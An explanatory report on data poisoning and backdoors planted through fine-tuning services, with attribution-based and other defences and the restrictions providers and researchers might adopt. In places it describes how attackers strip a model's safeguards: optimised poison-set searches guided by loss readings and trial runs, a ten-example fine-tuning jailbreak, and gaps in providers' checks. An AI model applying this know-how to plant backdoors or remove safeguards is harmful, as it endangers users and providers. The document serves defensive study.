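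Wu, Qi and colleagues (July 2026) designed the other DataShield to work on models other than those used to compute its scores. They record activations for harmful answers and for refusals, and find the main directions of each group. For a new example, they calculate what share of the squared length of its activations lies along each group's directions. If the activations are (3, 4) and a group's only direction is the first axis, the share is 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36. The risk score is the share for harmful answers minus the share for refusals, averaged over three source models.

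They then removed the riskiest Alpaca examples and fine-tuned four other models on the rest. On one set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 62.0 to 17.2 per cent for a Phi-3 model, from 32.1 to 11.4 for Qwen 3 4B, from 44.1 to 16.1 for Gemma 2 27B and from 24.2 to 8.8 for Gemma 3 12B. Removing random examples lowered the rate by only 2 or 3 points. The method can also mask a risky passage, so that the model still reads it but doesn't learn to produce it. Masking lowered the Phi-3 model's rate further, to 11.2 per cent, and it keeps the useful part of an example that filtering would remove entirely.

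### Testing the model first

Most customers of a fine-tuning service upload harmless data, and filtering all of it would waste computing time and remove useful examples. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with a safety test of the fine-tuned model. If the model passes, the provider releases it. If it fails, GradShield scores the data, removes the worst examples, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model and tests again.

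The score estimates how one training step on an example would change the model's safety. Let S be the degree to which the model, faced with a harmful request, prefers a first word typical of refusals to one typical of agreement. A step with learning rate η changes S by approximately

−η × g(x) · ∇S

where g(x) is the gradient on example x after the optimiser has rescaled it. A large positive dot product means that the example weakens refusals. One harmful request is enough to calculate the score, since scores from a single request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from nine others. GradShield sets its cutoff by checking whether the scores form one cluster or two, and adjusts it if the next model fails the safety test or performs badly on the customer's task.

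Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 ordinary dialogue summaries mixed with 100 examples of one of three kinds: openly harmful content, milder toxic content, or content that wasn't openly harmful but still weakened refusals. The table gives attack success rates and includes several defences that don't use attribution.

| Defence | Openly harmful | Milder | Not openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
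| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard filter | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| 100 added safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| Safe LoRA | 99% | 18% | 62% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Safe LoRA, which adjusts the parameters after fine-tuning, barely helped. Llama Guard, which screens the text, caught most openly harmful examples but missed many of the milder ones. Adding safety examples helped more on the milder data, where it did better than GradShield, than on the openly harmful data. None of the defences noticeably reduced the quality of the summaries.

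GradShield also worked when more of the data was harmful, although it sometimes needed a second round of filtering. When half the dataset was harmful, the attack success rate was 26 per cent after one round and 1 per cent after two. When 90 per cent was harmful, the rate was still 25 per cent after two rounds.

According to Hu and colleagues, scoring adds about 25 per cent to the computation for a typical fine-tuning job that goes through the data four times. With the second fine-tuning run included, the provider needs more than twice as much computation for a dataset that fails the first test as for one that passes. A harmless dataset requires almost no extra computation.

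The method depends on the safety test and on the model that calculates the scores. Hu and colleagues exclude backdoors, which an ordinary safety test would usually miss. They also found that filtering failed when the scores came from a model already trained on harmful data. A provider can avoid this by scoring with its original model.

### Tracing a fault back to its source

Once defenders have seen a model misbehave, they can use the bad output as the reference behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called representation gradient tracing, or RepT. RepT calculates how the model's activations would have to change to make an answer more likely, whereas most gradient methods calculate this for the parameters. It describes each example by its activations at the end of the prompt, joined to the gradient for the activations at the start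 of the answer. It then ranks training examples by their cosine similarity to the bad output.

RepT, an attribution method, was tested on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. Of these, 250 were poisoned, so a random ranking would have a precision of 5 per cent. On Llama 3 8B, all of RepT's top 100 examples were poisoned, whether the poison was openly harmful data or planted a backdoor. LESS, a gradient method for choosing fine-tuning data, had a precision of 45 per cent on the harmful data and 5 per cent on the backdoor, no better than chance. RepT also found at least 88 of 100 false statements hidden in a dataset of 1,000. On a model with 70 billion parameters, it took about five hours, roughly as long as LESS.

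These conditions favoured a similarity-based method, because all the backdoor examples shared a trigger and a style of answer, while the clean data came from an ordinary instruction dataset. Plain representation similarity did much worse when Jiao and colleagues added safe examples that looked like unsafe ones. RepT might do better on such data, but Li and colleagues did not test this. They measured how well RepT found the planted examples, not whether removing them got rid of the backdoor. The same group had already found, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, that plain representation similarity detected backdoor data more reliably than influence functions.

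Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Δ-Influence* that finding poisoned examples and repairing the model can be different tasks for image classifiers. They started from a single misclassified photograph and used EK-FAC to estimate the influence of every training image on it. Then they gave the photograph a random label, blurred, rotated or recoloured it, and repeated the calculation. The influence of poisoned images dropped sharply under almost every change, while the influence of clean images showed no clear trend. They removed the images with consistent drops and retrained the model.

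The tests covered three attacks on two datasets of 50,000 photographs each. In all six cases, retraining brought the attack success rate below 5 per cent. The best competing methods achieved this in three of the six.

One of the attacks was Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack by Geiping and colleagues. On the ten-class dataset, Δ-Influence flagged about 97 of the 500 poisoned images (19 per cent) and about 2,800 clean ones, a precision of 3.3 per cent. Yet removing the flagged images stopped the attack completely, and the model classified 91.0 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. When Li and colleagues instead removed the poisoned images that Δ-Influence had missed, about 80 per cent of the total, the attack still worked every time. Accuracy was then 92.2 per cent, so the false alarms lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

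False alarms did more harm on a smaller dataset in which 10 per cent of the images were poisoned. By the formula above, plain EK-FAC removed about 45 per cent of the data, and accuracy was 68.7 per cent, while Δ-Influence removed about 20 per cent, and accuracy was 79.7 per cent. Δ-Influence's precision rose from 49 to 67 per cent when it started from ten misclassified images instead of one.

The method must start from an actual failure. When Li and colleagues instead used a known poisoned training image as the reference, the attack on the ten-class dataset remained fully effective.

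Results for text are less convincing. In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, Li (2026) reversed the meaning of test sentences and looked for training examples whose influence stayed strong and unchanged, since the influence of an ordinary example should reverse too. The first version flagged 653 of 50,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 23 were poisoned. That precision of 3.5 per cent is only slightly better than choosing at random, since 2 per cent of the dataset was poisoned. Li had also picked test sentences rich in the trigger words, which a defender would not normally know.

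Combining six ways of altering the sentences worked much better in a test with 1,000 examples, 33 of them poisoned. One rule caught all 33 with 17 false alarms, and a stricter one caught 91 per cent with none. The paper reports an accuracy of 95.0 per cent for the stricter rule, but its other figures imply 99.7 per cent, so these results need checking. Memory limits ruled out the combined method on a model with 1.1 billion parameters. A simple cutoff caught every poisoned example there, but its precision of 5.9 per cent means it flagged about 85 per cent of the data.

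Li reports that removing 1 to 3 per cent of the data restored models to nearly clean performance. In one case, the attack had been weak, raising the share of positive classifications over 32 tasks only from 62.1 to 64.4 per cent. In the other, Li removed the 100 top-ranked examples from a school mathematics dataset, a little over 1 per cent of it, and the planted answer disappeared while accuracy stayed the same. Only 15 of those 100 were poisoned, so about 60 poisoned examples remained in the data. Perhaps a few examples had caused most of the effect, as with Witches' Brew, or perhaps the attack would have failed in a second training run anyway. Removing 100 random examples would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Li reports no such test.

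### Do defenders have the advantage?

Defenders can usually score the data with the real model after training, while attackers have to choose their examples before training. Reddy and colleagues' results with insecure code show how much this timing can matter.

The advantage of having the real model varies, however. Reddy and colleagues built SafeTulu using gradients from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and it still protected larger models from other families. Wu and colleagues calculated risk without using their target models at all. The general tendency to comply with harmful requests seems to look similar in many models, but a more specific fault may differ between them. When Reddy and colleagues used the corrupted Qwen model to compare the insecure code with harmful answers from the Mistral model, AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.247, well below chance.

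Interactions between examples can also help defenders, because removing part of a set that works together can weaken the whole attack. In one of Muhamed and colleagues' experiments, four poisoned examples were more than twice as effective as the first three alone. A filter with modest recall might therefore be enough against a small, carefully balanced set. It would do less against a large set of similar examples, any of which can replace the others. In the Δ-Influence experiments, one of the three image attacks stopped working only after the defender had removed nearly every poisoned image.

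The defender's main weakness is still not knowing what to look for. A provider worried that its model has stopped refusing harmful requests can use such requests as its reference, but no general collection of bad answers covers everything a backdoor might do. RepT and Δ-Influence need only one observed failure, but someone has to observe it first, possibly after it has done harm.

### Defences that need no attribution

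*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning and its defences, repeated the early doubts about influence functions in deep networks. Several defences avoid the problem.

Provenance records show where each training example came from, who supplied it and what has happened to it since. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, can show whether the file has changed since the developer approved it. These records don't show whether an example is harmful, and a trusted supplier can pass on bad data without knowing it. But the records make other defences more useful. If one contributor supplied all the poisoned examples and a filter catches only a fifth of them, the developer can trace those to the contributor and remove everything else from the same source.

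Robust training limits how much any small group of examples can affect the result. One version splits the dataset into many parts by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. Suppose 101 models classify an email, and 70 vote "spam" and 31 "not spam". Each added poisoned example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. With 19 such examples, the result would still be at least 51 to 50 for "spam", however the attacker chose them. But each model learns from only about 1 per cent of the data, so it is usually less accurate. The method also works much better for classification than for chatbots, whose answers are hard to count as votes.

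Tests run after training don't depend on how a fault arose. Comparing the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning can reveal damage from harmless-looking data that no text filter would flag. Other tests look for planted behaviour more directly. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), for instance, is about auditing fine-tuned models for biased content that an attacker has planted in the answers to one kind of task, such as summarising. All these tests can miss a fault that appears only under conditions the tester hasn't tried.

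### Tests against optimised poisons

Researchers have tested some image defences against optimised poisons, including Δ-Influence against Witches' Brew. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) tests another defence, which uses no attribution and needs no observed failure. It records the mean and variance of a network's activations at several depths for each training image, and calculates an average profile for each class. It then removes any image whose profile is closer to the average for another class than to the average for its labelled class. The idea is that a poisoned image has to move towards the class of the attacker's target to work.

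De Gaspari and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the training data, the training procedure and the network that computed the activations. They report that their filter outperformed earlier defences against several attacks, including gradient matching, and that the poisoned images it missed had no effect on the trained model. The filter relies on a robustly trained network to compute the activations. It also relies on class labels, which most text for language models doesn't have.

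None of the language-model defences described here was tested against a poison set selected or crafted for strength. The tests of GradShield used standard collections of harmful data, and those of RepT and Li's method used simple planted examples. Muhamed and colleagues had strong poison sets for language models but tried no active defences against them. Optimisation could make poison harder or easier to detect. A stronger set needs fewer examples, which gives a filter fewer chances to catch one, but each example may change the model more and so stand out more in an attribution score.

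## What should fine-tuning services and researchers restrict?

A provider that hides its model's gradients blocks only one way of choosing strong poison sets, since trial runs alone were enough to choose them in the experiment with Kimi K2.5. Some providers also fine-tune models that anyone can download, and an attacker can study those models without using the service. Researchers also have to decide what to publish, because the poison sets that would make defences easier to test would also help attackers.

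### What the services offer in late 2026

OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start a new job. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they came from. It will retire GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January, so a customer who fine-tunes that model in early January will be able to use the result for only a week or two. OpenAI does not present the closure as a safety measure.

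The remaining customers get limited feedback. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes two readings for each saved checkpoint. One is the loss on validation data, which the customer keeps out of training, and the other is the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly. The guide's sample loss of 0.134 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 87 per cent. Customers can also send questions to the checkpoints from the last three passes through the data, but they don't get the parameters or any gradients.

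After training, OpenAI tests the new model's answers in 13 categories, such as hate, instructions for self-harm and advice on committing crimes. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories caused the problem. The categories concern harmful content, so they leave out some behaviors that an attacker might plant, such as refusing ordinary requests, which was one of the backdoors in the experiments by Muhamed and colleagues.

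Microsoft offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud platform. In 2025, it stopped any job whose training data contained harmful content above a set severity, and told the customer which kinds of harm it had found. It also tested the finished model before the customer could deploy it. Microsoft says fine-tuning customers need an Azure subscription, but they paid nothing for a job that failed the data check. Not charging for rejected jobs is fair to honest customers, but it also lets an attacker learn for free what the filter rejects, so a provider with such a policy should count each customer's rejected files.

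The software company Tessl reported after OpenAI's announcement that business customers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's terms for Bedrock, published in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, require customers to follow Anthropic's usage and supported-countries policies. These terms cover the use of Claude in general and are not specific to fine-tuning.

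Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has gone in the opposite direction from OpenAI. It fully opened its fine-tuning service, Tinker, on 12 December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available* (2025). Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* announced that the service had dropped its waiting list, so anyone could sign up, and had added Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. In July 2026 the company released its own model, Inkling, under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the release as a bet that businesses want AI they can customise.

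Tinker's customers get much more detailed feedback than OpenAI's. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions*, the service returns the log-probability of every token in a training example as well as the total loss. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The total loss is 2.7, and 2.3 of that comes from the last token. A customer who saw only the average loss, 0.68, would not know that the last token caused most of it. Customers can also write their own loss functions and question a model while it is still training. Thinking Machines Lab calculates the gradients on its own computers.

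Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) let the company monitor customers' activity and data, by hand or automatically, but don't require it to. The company can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably decides that their use poses a security risk. Customers may not hide their identity, and they need the company's consent to trade the keys that give programs access to the service. The terms also let customers download fine-tuned versions of open models, and the company can't monitor what happens to those afterwards.

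Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers the company's own models, including downloaded copies. It prohibits users from removing a model's safeguards to produce prohibited content, such as malicious code or help with weapons. The policy gives the company grounds to act against customers it catches, but it doesn't create a technical barrier to removing the safeguards.

### What each restriction would achieve

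The table weighs five possible restrictions. The last column concerns attackers who download a model instead of using the service.

| Restriction | Public evidence of risk | Legitimate use lost | Do open-weight models make it ineffective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold gradients and influence scores for single examples | Mixed: Muhamed and colleagues found that such scores sometimes helped and sometimes did worse than chance | Finding mislabelled or damaging examples | Yes, if the attacker has the hardware to run the model |
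| Give less detailed loss readings | Indirect: loss guided the most successful search | Spotting weak points in the data, custom training methods | Yes, and other services may still offer the readings |
| Limit long series of near-identical jobs | Direct: 200 trial runs on a commercial service found a strong poison set | Adjusting settings, comparing datasets, research | Yes for smaller models, less so for very large ones |
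| End anonymous access | Indirect: an attacker could otherwise avoid limits on each customer | Privacy, easy access for students and small groups | Yes |
| Withhold ranked lists of damaging examples | Direct for the model used in the ranking, weaker for others | Repeating experiments, testing filters | Partly: anyone with the model and a public dataset can make a new ranking |

Today's customers would lose little if services withheld gradients, because neither OpenAI's guide nor Tinker's lists gradients for single examples among the results that customers receive. They would mainly lose future debugging tools. A provider could keep most of that benefit by calculating influence scores itself and telling the customer only that a batch of data seems mislabelled, without sharing a full ranking. It could also use the scores in its own filters, as GradShield does. This recommendation is an inference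 from evidence that scores occasionally help attackers. No experiment has measured how much safer a service becomes when it withholds them.

The case for hiding detailed loss readings is weaker, although loss did help in the 2026 search. When most random poison sets fail completely, only the loss shows which came closest to working. Muhamed and colleagues found that a model trained to predict success rates relied heavily on one example, while a model trained on losses learned patterns that held across many sets. Hiding detailed losses would therefore probably slow an attacker down, but the researchers did not measure how many extra trial runs the attacker would need.

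Hiding these readings would also considerably harm legitimate work. A customer can't write a custom loss function without knowing the probabilities that go into it, so Tinker would lose one of its main features. Fireworks AI, another fine-tuning service, gives its customers the same token-by-token readings, so if only one provider stopped offering them, an attacker could switch to another in an afternoon.

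Limits on trial runs have the best evidence behind them, but they are hard to set because good fine-tuning also takes repeated attempts. OpenAI tells its customers that the best approach is to keep iterating. A limit in the thousands would be too high, since most of the improvement in the 2026 search came from the first few hundred runs. But a strict limit would also restrict honest teams, which can easily reach a hundred runs by comparing several learning rates, dataset sizes and random seeds.

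An attacker who can download the model can avoid the limit by fine-tuning it on their own hardware, where no provider sees the runs. Muhamed and colleagues report that each small-scale run on Llama 3 8B took about three minutes on one high-end graphics processor, so 1,500 runs would take about three days. Full-scale runs took about 40 minutes each, so 1,500 would take nearly six weeks. Limits on a service are more useful for closed models and for open models so large that few people can fine-tune them on their own hardware.

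None of these restrictions would stop the simplest attacks. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) describes an early experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The attackers needed no attribution scores and no long series of trial runs. Ten is the smallest number of examples that OpenAI accepts. Raising that minimum would probably achieve little, because ordinary data did little to dilute the poison in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

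The brief concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Closing the service removes this risk, as OpenAI's withdrawal will for its own models, but it also removes the benefits. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning lets customers save money and time with shorter prompts, train on private data without including it in every request, and teach a small, cheap model to do one task well.

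Some of these customers will move to open-weight models, where the original developer has even less control. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* accepts that refusals are not a lasting safeguard once anyone can download a model and fine-tune it. Before releasing Inkling, the company adversarially fine-tuned versions of it to see what it could do without its safety training. The company also asked outside organisations to look for dangerous abilities, including helping with weapons and cyberattacks. They found none that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed.

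This approach addresses fine-tuning attacks at the right point, since no service can enforce limits on a model that people run themselves. But the standard is relative, so if every developer compares its model with the most capable open-weight models already available, each release can meet it while overall risk keeps rising.

### Screening, testing, identity checks and monitoring

Providers have alternatives to limiting what customers can see or do. Experiments support two of the measures in the table, while the case for the other two is based on inference.

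| Measure | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the training data | Tested on harmful data and simple backdoors | Some damaging data looks harmless |
| Test the finished model | Tested for lost refusals | Unknown triggers, and behaviour outside the test |
| Check customers' identity | Inference | Borrowed or stolen accounts |
| Compare jobs over time | Inference from the trial-run experiments | Jobs spread over several accounts or providers |

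A provider has to screen data before training if it wants to avoid paying for runs that it will later reject. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, found that harmless-looking data can get harmful behaviour past a provider's checks. Screening is still worthwhile because it catches careless attackers and honest mistakes, but a model whose data passes should still be tested later.

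Testing the finished model is more direct. It also fits NIST's view that a fine-tuning customer in effect controls the model, so the provider should judge the finished model, whatever the data looked like. With a method like GradShield, testing first also spares the provider from filtering harmless datasets.

These tests can reject honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer said that a model trained to turn questions about data into an analysis plan had failed OpenAI's safety check. The customer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, using the same data, random seed and settings, and it failed too. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from recurring, which suggests the check was at fault. Customers need a way to appeal, and whenever a provider changes its test, it should run the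 new version on models known to be harmless.

Tinker's customers can question a model while it is still training, so a test at the end would come too late to keep them from seeing harmful answers. The service would have to test each checkpoint before the customer could use it, which would slow down the interactive work it is meant to support. A sensible but untested compromise would be to run a short test at every checkpoint and a longer one before any download or public deployment.

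Identity checks make other limits harder to avoid, although they don't detect poison. Without them, one person could open 20 accounts and run 1,000 jobs under a limit of 50 for each customer. A provider could ask for more proof of identity as the number of jobs grows, so that someone who wants to fine-tune one small model would need only an ordinary account. It could also consider a customer's record. OpenAI's rule of July 2026 tied access to whether an organisation had recently used a fine-tuned model, though the rule's purpose was to wind down a service.

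Strict identity rules would most burden students, small companies and independent researchers, who have no long record with a provider. Researchers who study attacks can also be hindered by use policies. Tinker's prohibits harmful and deceptive uses in broad terms and has no exemption for security research, so a researcher who plants a backdoor to study it depends on the company's goodwill. Providers should offer written permission for such work, with agreed limits. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* similarly proposes giving outsiders who study closed models the least access their work requires, through a controlled interface.

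Monitoring across jobs would address the search by Muhamed and colleagues, in which no single run needed to look suspicious. The provider could compute a cryptographic hash of each training example and compare the hashes from different jobs. If two datasets of 1,000 examples each shared 990, they would contain 1,010 distinct examples between them, an overlap of 98 per cent. A hundred jobs with that much overlap, each with a few different examples, would be a reason to look more closely.

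Overlap would not prove an attack, because honest customers also change a few examples at a time to see what helps. Suppose one customer in 2,000 is an attacker, and the monitor flags every attacker but also 1 per cent of honest customers. It would then flag about 20 honest customers for each attacker. Overlap should therefore lead to a review, not to automatic suspension. The reviewer could check whether the finished models were also becoming less safe from job to job, which is much less likely in ordinary work.

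Storing hashes of training examples would intrude less on customers' privacy than storing the examples themselves. Thinking Machines Lab promises to keep customers' data only as long as necessary to provide the service and comply with the law, which makes it awkward to store old datasets for comparison. Hashes show whether two examples are identical without keeping their text. They can't match an example after even a small edit, but that matters less here, because the sign of a search is that a large part of the data stays the same from one dataset to the next. Counting jobs and failed checks requires no customer data. The company's terms treat such usage records separately and already allow it to use them for monitoring.

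An attacker could spread the jobs over several providers so that none of them saw the whole series. Providers could share information about suspected attackers, but that would raise serious confidentiality and fairness concerns, and a customer wrongly flagged by one provider might lose access to all of them. Providers would do better to start with their own records and find out how often the monitor is wrong.

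### What researchers should publish

*Infusion* discusses how research on attacks can help both defenders and attackers. Rosser and colleagues released their code with the paper. They argue that people who choose training data and design training procedures need to know when influence-guided poisoning succeeds and when it fails. They say immediate misuse is limited because the attacks require access to a proxy model's parameters and a lot of computing power. They hope the work will encourage investment in defences before such attacks become practical on a large scale.

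The point about access is weaker than it sounds. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosser and colleagues warn that open-weight models pose a particular risk, because an attacker could prepare edits on a public model and use them against a private one trained on similar data. They also note that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to guard against all of them. A better reason for releasing the code is that the attack hardly worked on language models, so it would be of little use today to someone who wanted to poison a chatbot. That could change if influence estimates for large models become more accurate.

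Rosser and colleagues suggest that developers could look for documents with unusual influence, keep records of where the data came from, or train the model in a way that prevents a few documents from having most of the influence. They propose these defences for future work and do not test them in the paper. The published code would at least give other researchers a starting point for such tests.

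Muhamed and colleagues make a stronger case that defenders need their results. They argue that a defence tested only against random or influence-guided poisoning has faced an attacker "operating far below capability". They want every such test to state how much searching the simulated attacker could do. They too released their code. Their work received funding from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which has an interest in knowing how vulnerable its models are.

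The argument for stronger tests is sound, because the language-model defences in the previous section might do worse against carefully chosen poison sets. NIST's argument for worst-case assumptions also supports them. Researchers should therefore describe the attacker when they report a test result, including the number of trial runs and whether the attacker had the target model or only a proxy. Reporting this takes almost no effort and doesn't help attackers.

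There is still a case for restricting access to the code. It is stronger for the 2026 search than for *Infusion*, because the search works on language models and doesn't need their parameters. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that the computing power it requires is increasingly within reach of motivated attackers. Attackers can use the code now, but defenders won't get much of the benefit until someone tests active defences against it.

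Withholding the code would have drawbacks too, since other researchers would find it harder to check the results. Because the paper describes the method in enough detail for a skilled programmer to rebuild it, withholding the code would mainly hold back people with less skill or patience. It would also hold back small defensive teams, who may not have time to rebuild an attack before testing a filter. The code is now public, and taking it down would achieve little because anyone who wanted a copy has had the chance to make one.

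Finished poison sets and ranked lists of damaging examples call for more caution than code because using them takes no skill. Their value to an attacker depends on how well they work on other models and how long they stay effective. An old list may do little harm, since the examples selected from Alpaca in 2024 had only a small effect on newer models. But such lists are also useful to researchers, since Wang and colleagues could test this only because they had the original examples.

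There is more reason to withhold a list for a current model, particularly if many people are fine-tuning that model. Withholding it would not stop a capable attacker, who could make a new ranking from a public dataset in about an hour with the right hardware. But the paper can report the success rates, the variation between runs and the comparison with random examples without the list, so there is little reason to save attackers even that effort. Other researchers could ask for the list and explain why they need it.

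Defenders could also test against strong poison sets without holding them. The researchers who found the sets, or an independent body, could keep them and run other people's defences against them. A team would submit its filter or training procedure and get back the attack success rate with and without it, along with the number of false alarms. Because the team couldn't see the poison sets, it couldn't adjust its filter to catch those particular examples, as it could if the sets were published. The organisers would have to limit submissions, since an attacker who could submit any number of defences might learn from the scores which examples were in the sets.

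These suggestions about publication are all inferences. Nobody has compared what attackers and defenders did after different kinds of release, so the benefit of withholding a list or delaying a paper is a matter of judgement. That judgement is easiest when a researcher finds a weakness in a particular service. If the provider hears about the problem before the public does, a short delay gives it time to change its checks and can prevent harm. With an open-weight model, people will already have copies that no one can update, so a delay mainly gives filter developers time to prepare.
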